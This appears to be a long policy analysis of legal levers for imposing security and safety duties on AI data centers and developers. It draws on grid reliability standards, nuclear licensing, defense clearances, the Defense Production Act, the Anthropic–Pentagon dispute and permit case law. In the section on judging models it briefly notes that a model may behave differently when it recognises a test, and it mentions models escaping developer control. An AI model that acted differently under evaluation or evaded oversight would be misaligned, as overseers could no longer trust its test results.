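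The companies that run the high-voltage grid have binding security duties without any special license. Bills to make reliability standards mandatory had existed since 1998, but Congress acted only after the August 2003 blackout in the Northeast, the worst in the country's history, according to First and Faugust (2025) in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*. In 2005 it added section 215 to the Federal Power Act, which creates an organization to write and enforce standards under FERC's supervision. FERC gave that job to NERC.

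The critical infrastructure protection standards, which FERC first approved in 2008, cover security. A company has to rank its computer systems by how much harm their loss could do to the grid. For the more important systems, it must check the backgrounds of people with access, control entry to buildings and networks, install software patches on a schedule, and prepare to recover from an attack.

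Industry specialists draft each standard and publish it for comment. Companies and other interested groups then vote, and NERC's board sends the standard to FERC. FERC can approve it or send it back but can't rewrite it. FERC can also order NERC to produce a standard on a particular subject. After gunmen damaged a California substation in 2013, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard on physical attacks, and NERC met the deadline.

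Section 215 gives companies nothing in return for meeting these standards. But another part of the act requires FERC to let transmission companies recover prudent compliance costs through their rates, so customers pay for much of the security. An AI developer that faces competition can't count on passing its costs on to customers.

### Audits and the Duke fine

Regional bodies such as Texas RE audit the companies, which must produce records showing that they followed each requirement. Companies report many violations themselves. One company found ten violations while preparing for an audit and reported all of them, according to NERC (2019). Companies have a reason to report because, as FERC explains, a penalty must take account of timely efforts to fix the problem. The maximum penalty was originally $1 million per violation per day.

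In January 2019, NERC announced a $10 million settlement with a company that had committed 127 violations between 2015 and 2018. NERC rated 13 of the violations serious and said that all of them together put the grid at serious risk. It withheld the company's name, but *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security* (Sobczak and Behr, 2019) identified it as Duke Energy. According to the trade news site CIO Dive, the company had reported most of the violations itself, and the causes included weak management oversight and poor training.

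The previous record fine was $2.7 million, according to the law firm Steptoe in *As Cyberattacks Loom, So Does Regulators' Increased Scrutiny of Utilities' Cybersecurity Systems*. But Duke's fine averaged only about $79,000 per violation, and the company took in the full amount in less than four hours. Duke had also paid $5,000 in 2010 for breaking some of the same standards, the campaigner Mabee writes in *Duke Redux*. Unlike Philadelphia Electric, Duke did not have to stop operating while it fixed the problems, and it would be hard to order a company to stop when millions of people depend on it for electricity.

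### Whether the standards made the grid safer

Good evidence on this question is scarce. The United States has had no known blackout caused by a cyberattack, but it had none before the standards either. The Duke case is mixed evidence, because the standards made a large utility look for and report its weaknesses, but the company had let many of them last for years while the standards were in force.

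Critics complain that a company can pass an audit without being secure, since its staff may spend their time collecting proof of compliance instead of looking for intruders. The standards also leave gaps, because Section 215 excludes local distribution lines and the standard on physical attacks covers only sites whose loss could destabilize the wider grid. In December 2022, gunfire at two Duke substations in North Carolina cut off about 45,000 customers. The standard was not designed to prevent attacks like this one, which left the wider grid stable.

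The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has moved away from checklists for similar reasons. The NRC says its new security inspections will assess a plant's overall security instead of reviewing a list of separate requirements. The new inspections will also use about half the resources, which may be part of the reason for the change.

Even a checklist would improve on the present rules for AI data centers, which include no federal duty to protect model weights. AI companies could draft standards much as utilities do, because their engineers know the systems best. The voting would be harder to copy, because NERC's voters include hundreds of utilities along with large customers and state regulators, while the few developers that build the most advanced AI models could agree among themselves on a weak standard. The government agency that approved the standards would need FERC's power to demand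 new ones, and enough of its own experts to recognize a bad draft.

### Judging an AI model without a reactor's gauges

The NRC could let Peach Bottom restart in stages partly because nuclear engineers agree on what to measure. Control rods absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction, and the company had to show that Unit 2 would stay shut down even with any one rod fully withdrawn. The rule required a margin of at least 0.38%, and Unit 2 tested at 2.37%. The company ran similar tests on relief valves, water levels and radiation.

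AI safety has no equivalent figure for how close a model is to escaping its developer's control. Evaluators can test whether a model can carry out a particular dangerous task, but experts disagree about which results should stop a release, and a model may behave differently if it recognizes the test. A regulator could let a developer release a model to 1% of its users, then to 10%, but would have no agreed measurements to check before each step.

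The gap matters much less for security. A regulator can already find out how many people can copy the weights, or how quickly a company removes a departing employee's access. NERC's auditors check the same sort of facts at a utility.

The NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant because of how people behaved there, not because of a reading from the reactor. If Congress gave an AI regulator a similar power, the regulator could stop a developer that switched off its own monitoring or hid an incident, without first proving that the model was dangerous. Deciding whether to allow a restart would be harder, because the regulator could confirm that the developer's staff were following the rules again but would have much less evidence about whether the model itself was safe to run.

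## Defense contractors: security clearance as the price of access

A software company does not need a license to operate, as a nuclear plant does, but the US government will not let it work with classified information until it holds a facility clearance, an official finding that the company is eligible for such access. Companies that want this work accept scrutiny of their owners, managers and buildings that few regulators could impose on an ordinary business.

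AI developers face the same choice. The tenant of the 500 MW campus would need a clearance to run its models on intelligence agencies' classified data, but it could ignore the clearance system if it sold only to the public.

### How a company gets cleared

Under the National Industrial Security Program, which dates from 1993, a company can't apply for its own clearance. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it for work that requires classified access. The eCFR regulation *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* also requires the company to exist under American law, operate in the United States or its territories, and have a record of lawful conduct. The company may not use its clearance in advertising.

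The government must individually investigate and clear the company's senior manager, its security officer and the official responsible for insider threats. The company can sometimes formally exclude other key managers from classified information instead of getting them cleared. Personal clearances normally go only to US citizens, so an AI developer with many foreign researchers would have to keep them out of its classified projects. A company that wants to store classified material on its own premises needs a separate approval.

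A company with foreign investors can still qualify for a security clearance. It discloses its foreign owners, lenders and income, and the government chooses a remedy based largely on how much power the owner has.

| Foreign owner's position | Usual remedy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Too few votes for a board seat | Board resolution | The board certifies every year that the owner has no access to secrets |
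| A board seat but no control | Security control agreement | At least one cleared American joins the board as an outside director |
| Effective control | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a minority of board seats, and access to the most sensitive secrets may need extra approval |
| Effective control, with no limits on the company's access | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared Americans vote the owner's shares |

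Under the last three remedies, the company must set up a security committee of cleared directors and report every breach of the agreement, including accidental ones, to the government each year. It may also have to separate its computer networks from its parent's, according to the foreign ownership section of the regulation in the eCFR. Several leading AI developers have taken money from Gulf state investment funds, and similar agreements could keep such investors away from model weights.

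In May 2026 the Defense Department proposed reviewing the foreign ownership of many contractors that have no security clearance, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *Defense Contractors Must Disclose Thy Owner*.

### Inspections and the loss of a clearance

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities. It carried out 4,634 security reviews in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026). At that rate, reviewing every facility once would take about 2.7 years, although Defense Department guidance generally calls for a review every 12 or 18 months.

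DCSA recorded 815 security violations that were open at some point that year, and contractors had reported most of them. Many were "data spills", in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system. About 70% of the violations were closed by September 2025. DCSA also recorded 1,032 weaknesses that companies had yet to fix, most often in their procedures, staff training or decisions about who could see classified information.

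These totals look low for so many facilities, probably because DCSA can check so little. It had 329 industrial security staff in the field in 2025, or one for every 38 facilities, whereas each nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors. Agency officials told GAO that for each year a review is late, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many weaknesses. In 2023 DCSA asked for several hundred more staff and also offered cheaper options, but the Pentagon had adopted none of them by September 2025. An AI regulator would have only a handful of leading developers to oversee, so it could inspect each one much more closely.

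The penalties are easier to use than the threat to end a data center's lease because the first one can reduce a company's future sales without immediately halting a project that the military needs. DCSA can "invalidate" a clearance, which stops the company from bidding for or winning new classified contracts but lets it continue existing work if the customer agrees. If the company still can't or won't protect secrets, DCSA can revoke the clearance, and the company must return or dispose of its classified material.

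The clearance system has a serious gap for AI safety because it may leave a model's original weights unprotected. A president's power to classify information generally covers only what the government owns or controls, or what was produced for it, with an exception for nuclear weapons data. A developer that trains a model with private money owns the weights, which are not classified. Its clearance would protect the military data it handles and perhaps a special version of the model, but the original weights could be stored in a commercial data center under whatever security the developer chose.

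### Cybersecurity certification

Much defense information is sensitive but unclassified, such as drawings for aircraft parts. Since the end of 2017, the Defense Department has required suppliers that hold such information to follow 110 security requirements published by NIST. For years, it mostly relied on suppliers' own assurances that they complied.

Relying on contractors to assess their own cybersecurity worked poorly. In 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general found that contractors were not consistently using multifactor authentication or strong passwords. One supplier, MORSECORP, gave itself a cybersecurity score of 104 out of 110 in 2021. An outside consultant told it the following year that its true score was minus 142, but it didn't correct the record until after it received a government subpoena. It paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case.

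The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was supposed to check suppliers' cybersecurity instead of taking it on trust. A supplier must reach the level a contract specifies before it can win that contract.

| Level | What it protects | Requirements | Planned assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information not meant for the public | 15 | Self-assessment every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | 110 | Self-assessment or an outside assessor, every three years |
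| 3 | Sensitive information that advanced hackers are likely to target | The same 110 and 24 more | Government assessors |

The department planned to phase these checks in over several years. Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025) explains that the first phase, from November 10, 2025, relied on self-assessments. Outside certification for Level 2 would start in the second year and Level 3 certification in the third, before the program expanded to cover all contracts.

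The Department of War suspended the second phase of CMMC on July 13, 2026, four months before it was due to start. Officials feared that the requirements would drive companies out of defense work, and the cost to small businesses was estimated at more than $7 billion, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). Suppliers must still meet the 110 requirements, but the department again relies on self-assessments and a few government checks, according to its CMMC page.

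The department's request for comments drew more than 1,100 responses, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). That is weak evidence that the checks were unnecessary, since many respondents would have had to pay for them. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, made the better argument that a certificate shows only how secure a company was on the day of the assessment. In October a task force set out short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

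CMMC was vulnerable because it put the same demands on machine shops as on large arms makers. Leading AI developers spend billions on computing, so they could hardly claim that an outside security audit would put them out of business. They could argue that it would slow them down, though, and the Pentagon currently prioritizes speed.

### The Defense Production Act

Clearances and certifications apply only to companies that want defense work. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make demands of companies that don't want it. The act has attracted people who want faster AI construction, including the supporters of H.R. 5927 and Special Compute Zones.

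The Defense Production Act is best known for priority orders, which a manufacturer generally has to accept and fill before its other customers' orders. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, though the maximum fine is only $10,000. The president can also allocate scarce materials and services, but presidents have seldom used this power since the Cold War.

The act also provides loans, loan guarantees and purchase commitments to help companies expand production. The plan for Special Compute Zones would attach security terms to such loans. Another provision protects competitors from antitrust lawsuits when they make voluntary agreements to cooperate on national defense. The government used such an agreement in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. AI developers could perhaps use one to share information about dangerous model behavior,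 but joining would be voluntary.

None of these powers lets the government regulate safety in general. A priority order for an AI model could specify how the government's copy must be secured, much as an order for a truck can specify armor. It would be a stretch to use the same power to make a developer test the models it sells to other customers, or to stop it from releasing one.

President Biden came closest to using the Defense Production Act for AI safety in 2023, when he relied on its power to collect information from industry. He ordered developers training very large models to tell the Commerce Department how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. The order did not require them to fix any problems the tests revealed. The Commerce Department was still working on a rule to require regular reports when President Trump revoked the order.

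Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gives September 30, 2026 as the latest expiration date, and its report *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would add five years. The provision for voluntary agreements is permanent.

### AI security in the 2026 defense act

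Congress used the department's buying power more directly in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, enacted on December 18, 2025. According to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, the section requires the department to develop a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI it buys, and to weigh the requirements' costs against their benefits. The legal publication Lawfare notes that the standards will become requirements in the relevant contracts. In *CMMC for AI*, Ferraro, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, compares the plan to the supplier certification program, which was still moving forward when the act passed.

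Unlike designation as critical infrastructure, section 1513 gives developers a reason to comply, because they can't win the contract otherwise. It also applies to the seller of the model, who controls the weights, which avoids the gap between operator and developer. How much protection it provides will depend on which copies of the model it covers. If the military's copy sat in a secure facility while the developer served nearly the same model from ordinary data centers, a thief would steal the less protected copy.

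Several other sections of the act also concern AI:

- Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy on AI security within 180 days, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025).
- Section 1532 bans AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, including DeepSeek's models. Contractors may not use it either, though the secretary can grant waivers, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).
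- Section 1533 creates a team to assess the department's major AI systems by 2028 (AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025)).
- Section 6601 tells the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, as Lawfare reports.

The section 6601 guidance addresses the main worry about model weights most directly, but it is not binding. The ban on foreign AI is binding, but it is the easiest to satisfy because most American contractors can choose another model.

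### The dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic* reports that Anthropic refused to let its Claude models be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. When the two sides renegotiated, the department asked Anthropic to remove some of its restrictions, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*.

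The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. It had a reasonable argument, since voters can hold a president, but not a software supplier, responsible for how the military fights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that current models were too unreliable to fire weapons without human involvement, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI made possible. He also said the department had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to remove its safeguards. No court has decided whether a priority order under the act can make a company build a version of its product that it refuses to sell.

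The government used a different lever against Anthropic. On February 27 and March 3, 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work. Judge Rita Lin describes these steps in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and calls the government's record for them "slim". One of the statutes involved defines a supply chain risk as a danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, which is quite different from Anthropic's open refusal to allow two uses of its product.

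The courts have reached different results. Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26. But the department had relied on two statutes, and on April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., declined to suspend the designation under the second while the case continued (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026)). In August Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful, writing that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a risk (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). After one of the department's defeats, Undersecretary Emil Michael said the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain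 risk' despite court ruling*).

Even if Anthropic won completely, the department could still buy from someone else. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within a day of Trump's order. A developer that insists on limits can therefore lose the business to a rival.

The ban on contractors was a much stronger threat than the loss of one contract. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all defense contractors, and they also supply computing to Anthropic or sell its models to their own customers. Taken literally, the ban could have cut Anthropic off from much of the infrastructure it runs on. The government used this pressure against Anthropic for keeping safety restrictions. A government could put the same pressure on cloud companies to isolate a developer whose models really were dangerous, but it would need evidence of the danger.

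The Defense Department may want different terms in its contracts than advocates of AI safety conditions do. Congress could limit the department's discretion by writing the terms into law, and it has an opportunity to do so each year in the defense bill. Drafts of the fiscal 2027 bill include provisions on autonomous weapons and AI procurement, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

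## Legal limits on attaching AI safety conditions to permits

The Defense Department can write security terms into a contract because nobody has to sell to it. An operator can't avoid the county or the utility as easily, so American courts look more closely at the conditions those bodies impose. Courts require a nexus, a link between the condition and the purpose of the permit or of the power behind it. How close the link must be depends on which power officials are using.

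### From a beach path to a traffic fee

In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a couple wanted to replace a small beach house with a bigger one. The commission would grant a permit only if they let the public walk along their strip of beach, because the new house would block the view of the sea from the road. The Supreme Court held that a path along the beach would do nothing for the view from the road, so the condition lacked an "essential nexus" to the commission's reason for regulating the building.

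*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a limit on how much a permit condition can demand. The city required an Oregon shopkeeper who wanted a larger store to give up land for a floodplain greenway and a cycle path. The Court accepted that a bigger store could worsen flooding and traffic, but found that the city had not shown its demand was roughly proportional to those effects.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), a Florida landowner had offered to protect nearly three-quarters of his property in return for permission to build on the rest, but the water district wanted more. According to SCOTUSblog's *Opinion recap*, the justices ruled 5 to 4 that both tests also apply when the government demands money or refuses the permit. A county therefore can't avoid the tests by denying a permit because the owner rejected an unlawful condition.

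In *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024), a California county had charged a man $23,420 toward its roads before he could put up a prefabricated house. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the *Nollan* and *Dolan* tests apply even when a legislature sets the permit condition. Justice Barrett, quoting *Nollan*, wrote that it would be "an out-and-out plan of extortion" for a planning commission to grant a permit only if it could hold its holiday party in the owner's backyard.

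### A county that wants the models tested

Suppose a county will approve a 500 MW data center campus only if its tenant submits every new AI model to outside evaluators before release. The operator sues, comparing the condition to the Supreme Court's example in *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* of a planning commission that denies a building permit unless the landowner lets it hold its annual holiday party in her backyard.

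The comparison may not work, because the nexus and proportionality tests apply when a landowner must give up property or pay money, and the county has asked for neither. Its lawyers would call the condition a limit on how the site operates, like a ban on night deliveries. In *Sheetz* the Court distinguished such limits from demands for property or money. Courts generally uphold these limits if they are reasonably necessary to a substantial public purpose and leave the property with enough value.

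The operator could reply that a model is property too, since the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) and model weights are probably trade secrets. But that case also helps the county, because the Court found no taking when pesticide makers submitted safety data in return for a registration whose terms they knew. The *Koontz* majority also relied on a "direct link" between the demand and a specific parcel of land. That link seems weaker here, because the models belong to the tenant and could run anywhere.

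The county would therefore probably avoid these tests if the evaluators only sent questions to the model. Its legal position would be weaker if it demanded a copy of the weights or a right to enter the server halls, because the right to keep people out is a central part of owning property.

| County's condition | Do the nexus and proportionality tests apply? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for a wider road and another fire engine | Yes | Valid if the amount roughly matches the campus's effects |
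| Pay $5 million toward AI safety research | Yes | Invalid, because the money has nothing to do with local land use |
| Admit county inspectors to the server halls | Probably | Valid for fire and electrical safety, but not for examining models |
| Install a power cutoff for fire crews | Probably not | Valid as a building safety measure |
| Submit models for outside testing | Probably not | Invalid anyway, because zoning law is unlikely to authorize it |

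The county's plan would most likely fail on the last row. A county has only the powers its state gives it, and zoning laws generally concern the effects of buildings on their surroundings, such as noise, traffic and water use. A dangerous model could harm the county's residents just as easily if the developer trained it in the next state. Refusing the campus wouldn't protect them, so the risk is hard to describe as an effect of the building. A state court could strike down the condition on this ground without considering the Constitution.

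A power cutoff for fire crews is a fairly promising permit condition. The county could justify it by the danger of fighting a fire among live electrical equipment and batteries, and it could cover the generators as well as the grid supply. It would give fire crews a working way to shut down the facility, but only for fires.

A state legislature could supply the missing authority by requiring model testing at every data center above, say, 100 MW. If it also charged a flat fee per megawatt to pay for the tests, an operator could invoke *Sheetz*. The Court left open whether a condition on a whole class of properties must be as closely tailored as one aimed at a single project. The Federalist Society notes that Justice Gorsuch thinks it must, while Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, stressed that the Court had not decided.

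But a state that can pass such a law has little reason to work through building permits. It can regulate the developer directly, as California, New York and Illinois have done. It can also attach terms to tax breaks. The AI Now Institute suggests requiring good working conditions, and a state could also require companies to keep model weights secure. Companies have no right to a sales tax exemption, so a state can refuse one much more freely than a county can refuse a building permit.

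### What "public interest" means in energy law

Grid connections seem better suited to AI safety conditions, because energy statutes tell regulators to serve the public interest, which surely includes preventing an AI disaster. Civil rights groups made a similar argument in 1972 when they asked the Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, to require equal employment opportunity at the companies it regulated. The commission refused, saying there was no "necessary nexus" between its economic regulation and the companies' hiring.

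In *NAACP v. FPC* (1976), all eight participating U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that the Federal Power Commission could not adopt a proposed rule against employment discrimination by the companies it regulated. Justice Stewart wrote that Congress clearly could have given the commission power to fight discrimination, but hadn't. The words "public interest" in a regulatory statute take their meaning from the statute's purposes and are "not a broad license to promote the general public welfare". The main purpose here was plentiful energy at reasonable prices.

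The commission could still consider discrimination if it affected rates. For example, a company that owes back pay after losing a discrimination case pays twice for the same work, so the commission should stop it from passing the second payment on to customers. Justice Powell added that vaguer costs, such as the inefficiency of demoralized workers, were too speculative to count.

An AI safety condition would also have to be justified by its effect on the grid. An intruder who could switch a 500 MW campus off and on might unbalance the grid, much as the accidental disconnections in Virginia did. If FERC has jurisdiction over the connection, it could reasonably want operators to secure the equipment that controls their power use. If an AI agent manages that equipment, FERC could reasonably want the agent tested too.

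A condition requiring security for model weights is harder to justify, because copying the weights doesn't change the campus's power draw. FERC could argue that a stolen model might help an attacker break into a utility. That is true, but it is equally true of a model trained abroad or on a campus that generates all its own power. The risk comes from what the model can do, not from the campus's grid connection. A court following *NAACP* would probably reject the argument for that reason. Any security term that FERC added through its large load docket, RM26-4, would face the same objection.

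Regulators have a more limited option in setting electricity rates. If a security failure closed a data center campus and left new power lines unused, they could keep the cost of the lines off other customers' bills. That would give the operator some reason to prevent such failures, but it would not let regulators inspect a model.

In *NAACP*, the justices acknowledged that the commission could consider more than energy, including conservation, the environment and competition. The U.S. Supreme Court had already held, in a 1973 case about a utility's bond issue, that the commission must generally weigh harm to competition. The *NAACP* Court also distinguished the Federal Communications Commission's employment rules, because that agency had to ensure that broadcasters' programs reflected the tastes of minority groups. The test is whether the condition serves a purpose Congress gave the agency,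 and no energy statute has AI safety as a purpose.

Chief Justice Burger argued in his separate opinion that Congress had already made another agency responsible for employment discrimination, so a second set of rules invited conflict. If Congress creates an AI regulator, FERC's case for regulating AI models will become even weaker.

State utility commissions work under their own statutes, which state courts may read more broadly. A legislature could also add AI security to the factors a commission must consider.

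### The government as landlord and funder

A federal agency has more freedom to set conditions when it offers its own land or money, as with the security and evaluation terms in Biden's leases. The landowner cases protect people from having to give up property to build on land they already own, but nobody has a right to build on government land. The AI Now Institute points out that federal facilities are also generally immune from state permitting unless Congress clearly waives the immunity, as it did in the Clean Air Act. A private tenant can't count on the same protection, since in 1987 the Supreme Court refused to rule out a California permit requirement for a company mining in a national forest.

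The main limit on funding conditions is that they should stay within the program. In 2013 the Supreme Court considered a law that funded groups fighting HIV only if they adopted a policy opposing prostitution. The Court ruled that Congress could decide what the grants paid for but could not require American groups to profess a belief to receive them, because that requirement governed what they said outside the program.

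A loan agreement could require an AI developer to secure and test the models it trains at the funded campus. A term covering every model the company trains anywhere would be much easier to challenge in court. A term requiring the company to declare publicly that advanced AI threatens humanity would probably fail.

Reporting conditions carry less legal risk when they require facts rather than opinions and keep the reports confidential. Requiring a confidential account of who can access a model's weights is ordinary contract supervision, while requiring a company to publish opinions about a model's dangers comes closer to compelled speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

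An agency also needs a statute that allows the condition. In 2021 President Biden required federal contractors' employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19, relying on a law about efficient government purchasing. Several appeals courts blocked the mandate, largely because the law did not clearly authorize so broad a health rule. An order requiring every federal supplier to submit its AI models for testing would invite the same challenge, unlike a security specification for software the government is buying.

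### Whether federal law overrides state AI rules

Federal law can override, or preempt, conflicting state law. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no statute that generally preempts state AI rules, so the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois stand. President Trump has been trying to weaken such laws since December 2025. His executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

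An executive order can't preempt state law by itself, and the legal theories behind this one are fairly weak. The task force is to argue that some state laws regulate business beyond the state's borders. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, even though most of the farms were in other states. The broadband penalty also has a nexus problem, because conditions on federal grants to states must relate to the purpose of the money. The administration says a patchwork of AI laws would slow the growth of applications that need fast networks, which is a rather thin connection.

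Agencies have only made proposals. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal consumer law impliedly preempts conflicting state AI laws such as Colorado's, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI had sued over the Colorado law, but the state replaced it with a weaker one in May before any court ruled. Other states kept legislating, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June.

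In his order, Trump told his advisers not to ask Congress to preempt state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", apart from general permitting reforms. This exemption applies only to the advisers' legislative proposal, so it doesn't restrain the task force or protect the broadband money. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the order breaks the administration's promise to exempt such laws. A rule about the models inside a data center might not count as an infrastructure law. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes the White House's view that AI development is inherently interstate and that states should not regulate it.

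The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would settle much of this. The bill, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would bar "any State or political subdivision" from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A county is a political subdivision, so the testing condition on the example campus would probably be unlawful. The bill would be less likely to block rules on energy and water, because it preserves generally applicable laws.

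Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. Renewal would require a new finding, and a violation could cost $10 million a day. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on that ground. The Energy Department might therefore no longer be able to use a lease for the same purpose, though this would matter little if the Secretary's power worked.

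According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill has been pending in committee since July. It will lapse in January, when the new Congress begins with Democrats controlling the House. On November 19 Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models but override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, expects any preemption to need support from both parties. A state that writes conditions now should allow for the possibility that Congress will replace them.

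### The need for clear words from Congress

Federal agencies also have limited room to read AI powers into older statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court said that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide a question of vast economic and political importance. Two years later, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. An energy regulator that claimed control over the release of AI models under a 1935 statute would probably lose on both grounds. The FCC made a more modest attempt to find a network security duty in the 1994 wiretap law, but the commission withdrew it under new leadership within a year.

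The Institute for Law & AI argues that recent federal action on AI has relied on powers not designed for frontier systems and has not given companies due process. It wants legislation as soon as possible. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could write permitting law specifically for data center energy projects, so Congress could also attach duties to faster permits.

Britain and Australia have fewer of these problems. British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament, and Australia's constitution gives its parliament wide power to regulate companies, though it must provide fair terms when it acquires property. Both parliaments could impose AI safety duties through a new law, so neither country needs to rely on a planning or energy law that wasn't written for AI. Congress could do the same, but a British or Australian government can usually get its bills through the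 lower house, while an American president often can't.

### The legal hooks, from strongest to weakest

This ranking reflects how likely a court is to uphold a duty to secure and test AI models, not how many models the duty would cover.

| Rank | Legal hook | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A new act of Congress | Congress can regulate interstate business directly, which leaves mainly free speech and property objections |
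| 2 | Federal purchase contracts | Buyers can specify what they want, and Congress has already told the Defense Department to set AI security terms |
| 3 | Federal leases | The government has broad rights as owner, but its leverage is limited to the site |
| 4 | Federal loans and grants | Conditions can govern the funded project, if a statute allows them and they don't dictate speech elsewhere |
| 5 | State laws and tax breaks | States have general power to legislate, but Congress could override them |
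| 6 | Grid connection terms | These can cover power controls and emergency cutoffs, but probably not weights or model testing |
| 7 | County zoning | The county's power concerns land, and the risk from a model hardly depends on where the building is |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. State laws already bind developers, while no known lease protects model weights, so someone who wanted results this year might rank state laws second. They rank lower here because Congress could displace them with a single clause. The list omits critical infrastructure designation because adding a sector gives no agency the power to impose a condition.

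## What conditions on a data center can and cannot do about the AI inside it

Even a condition that a court upholds can do little about AI, because the company it binds may not control the model. The eight cases below differ in what a company gets, what it owes in return and who can stop it from operating.

| Case | Status | Privilege | Duty | Who checks | Sanction | Power to stop operation | Does the law join privilege to duty? |
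|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a US critical infrastructure sector (proposed) | Sector listing | Advice and threat intelligence | At most, cyber incident reports | CISA | Subpoena, then court action | None | No |
| US federal land | Tenant | Land free of local zoning | Ownership and site rules; Biden's order added model security and evaluation | Energy or Defense Department | Loss of the lease | Only by ending the lease | Yes, but with no required AI terms since 2025 |
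| Texas grid | Large load | Grid connection | Accept emergency cutoffs, disclose generators, ride through disturbances | Utility, ERCOT and state commission | Refusal or disconnection | Grid supply only, in a shortage | Yes, for grid duties |
| Britain | Critical national infrastructure | Help during incidents; growth zones separately | Cybersecurity and incident reports, under the Bill | Ofcom and the technology ministry | Fines of up to £17 million or 4% of turnover | Perhaps, by ministerial direction | No |
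| Australia | Critical asset, if it passes a legal test | None | Registration, risk program, incident reports | Home Affairs | Civil penalties; prosecution for disobeying an emergency order | Emergency orders | No, but the status brings the duty |
| US telecommunications | Carrier or cable licensee | Limits on local refusals; cable licenses | Wiretap access; cable security | FCC, Team Telecom and the courts | Fines; loss of license | Ending a company's authority to serve; halting traffic on some cables | Only for cables |
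| US energy | Licensed dam or reactor | Permission to operate; land-taking for dams; capped liability for reactors | Safety rules, insurance, resident inspectors | FERC and the NRC | Fines; loss of license | Immediate shutdown of a reactor | Mostly, but not for grid companies |
| US defense | Cleared facility | Classified work | Protect secrets, clear key staff, limit foreign influence | DCSA | Loss of new contracts, then of the clearance | None over other business | Yes |

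When a law ties a benefit to a duty, the body that grants the benefit can usually withdraw it, as the NRC can with a reactor license. This gives the company a reason to comply, but the company can also avoid the duty by turning down the benefit, as a developer does when it stays off federal land. Australian operators can't avoid their duties this way, because the duties come with the asset.

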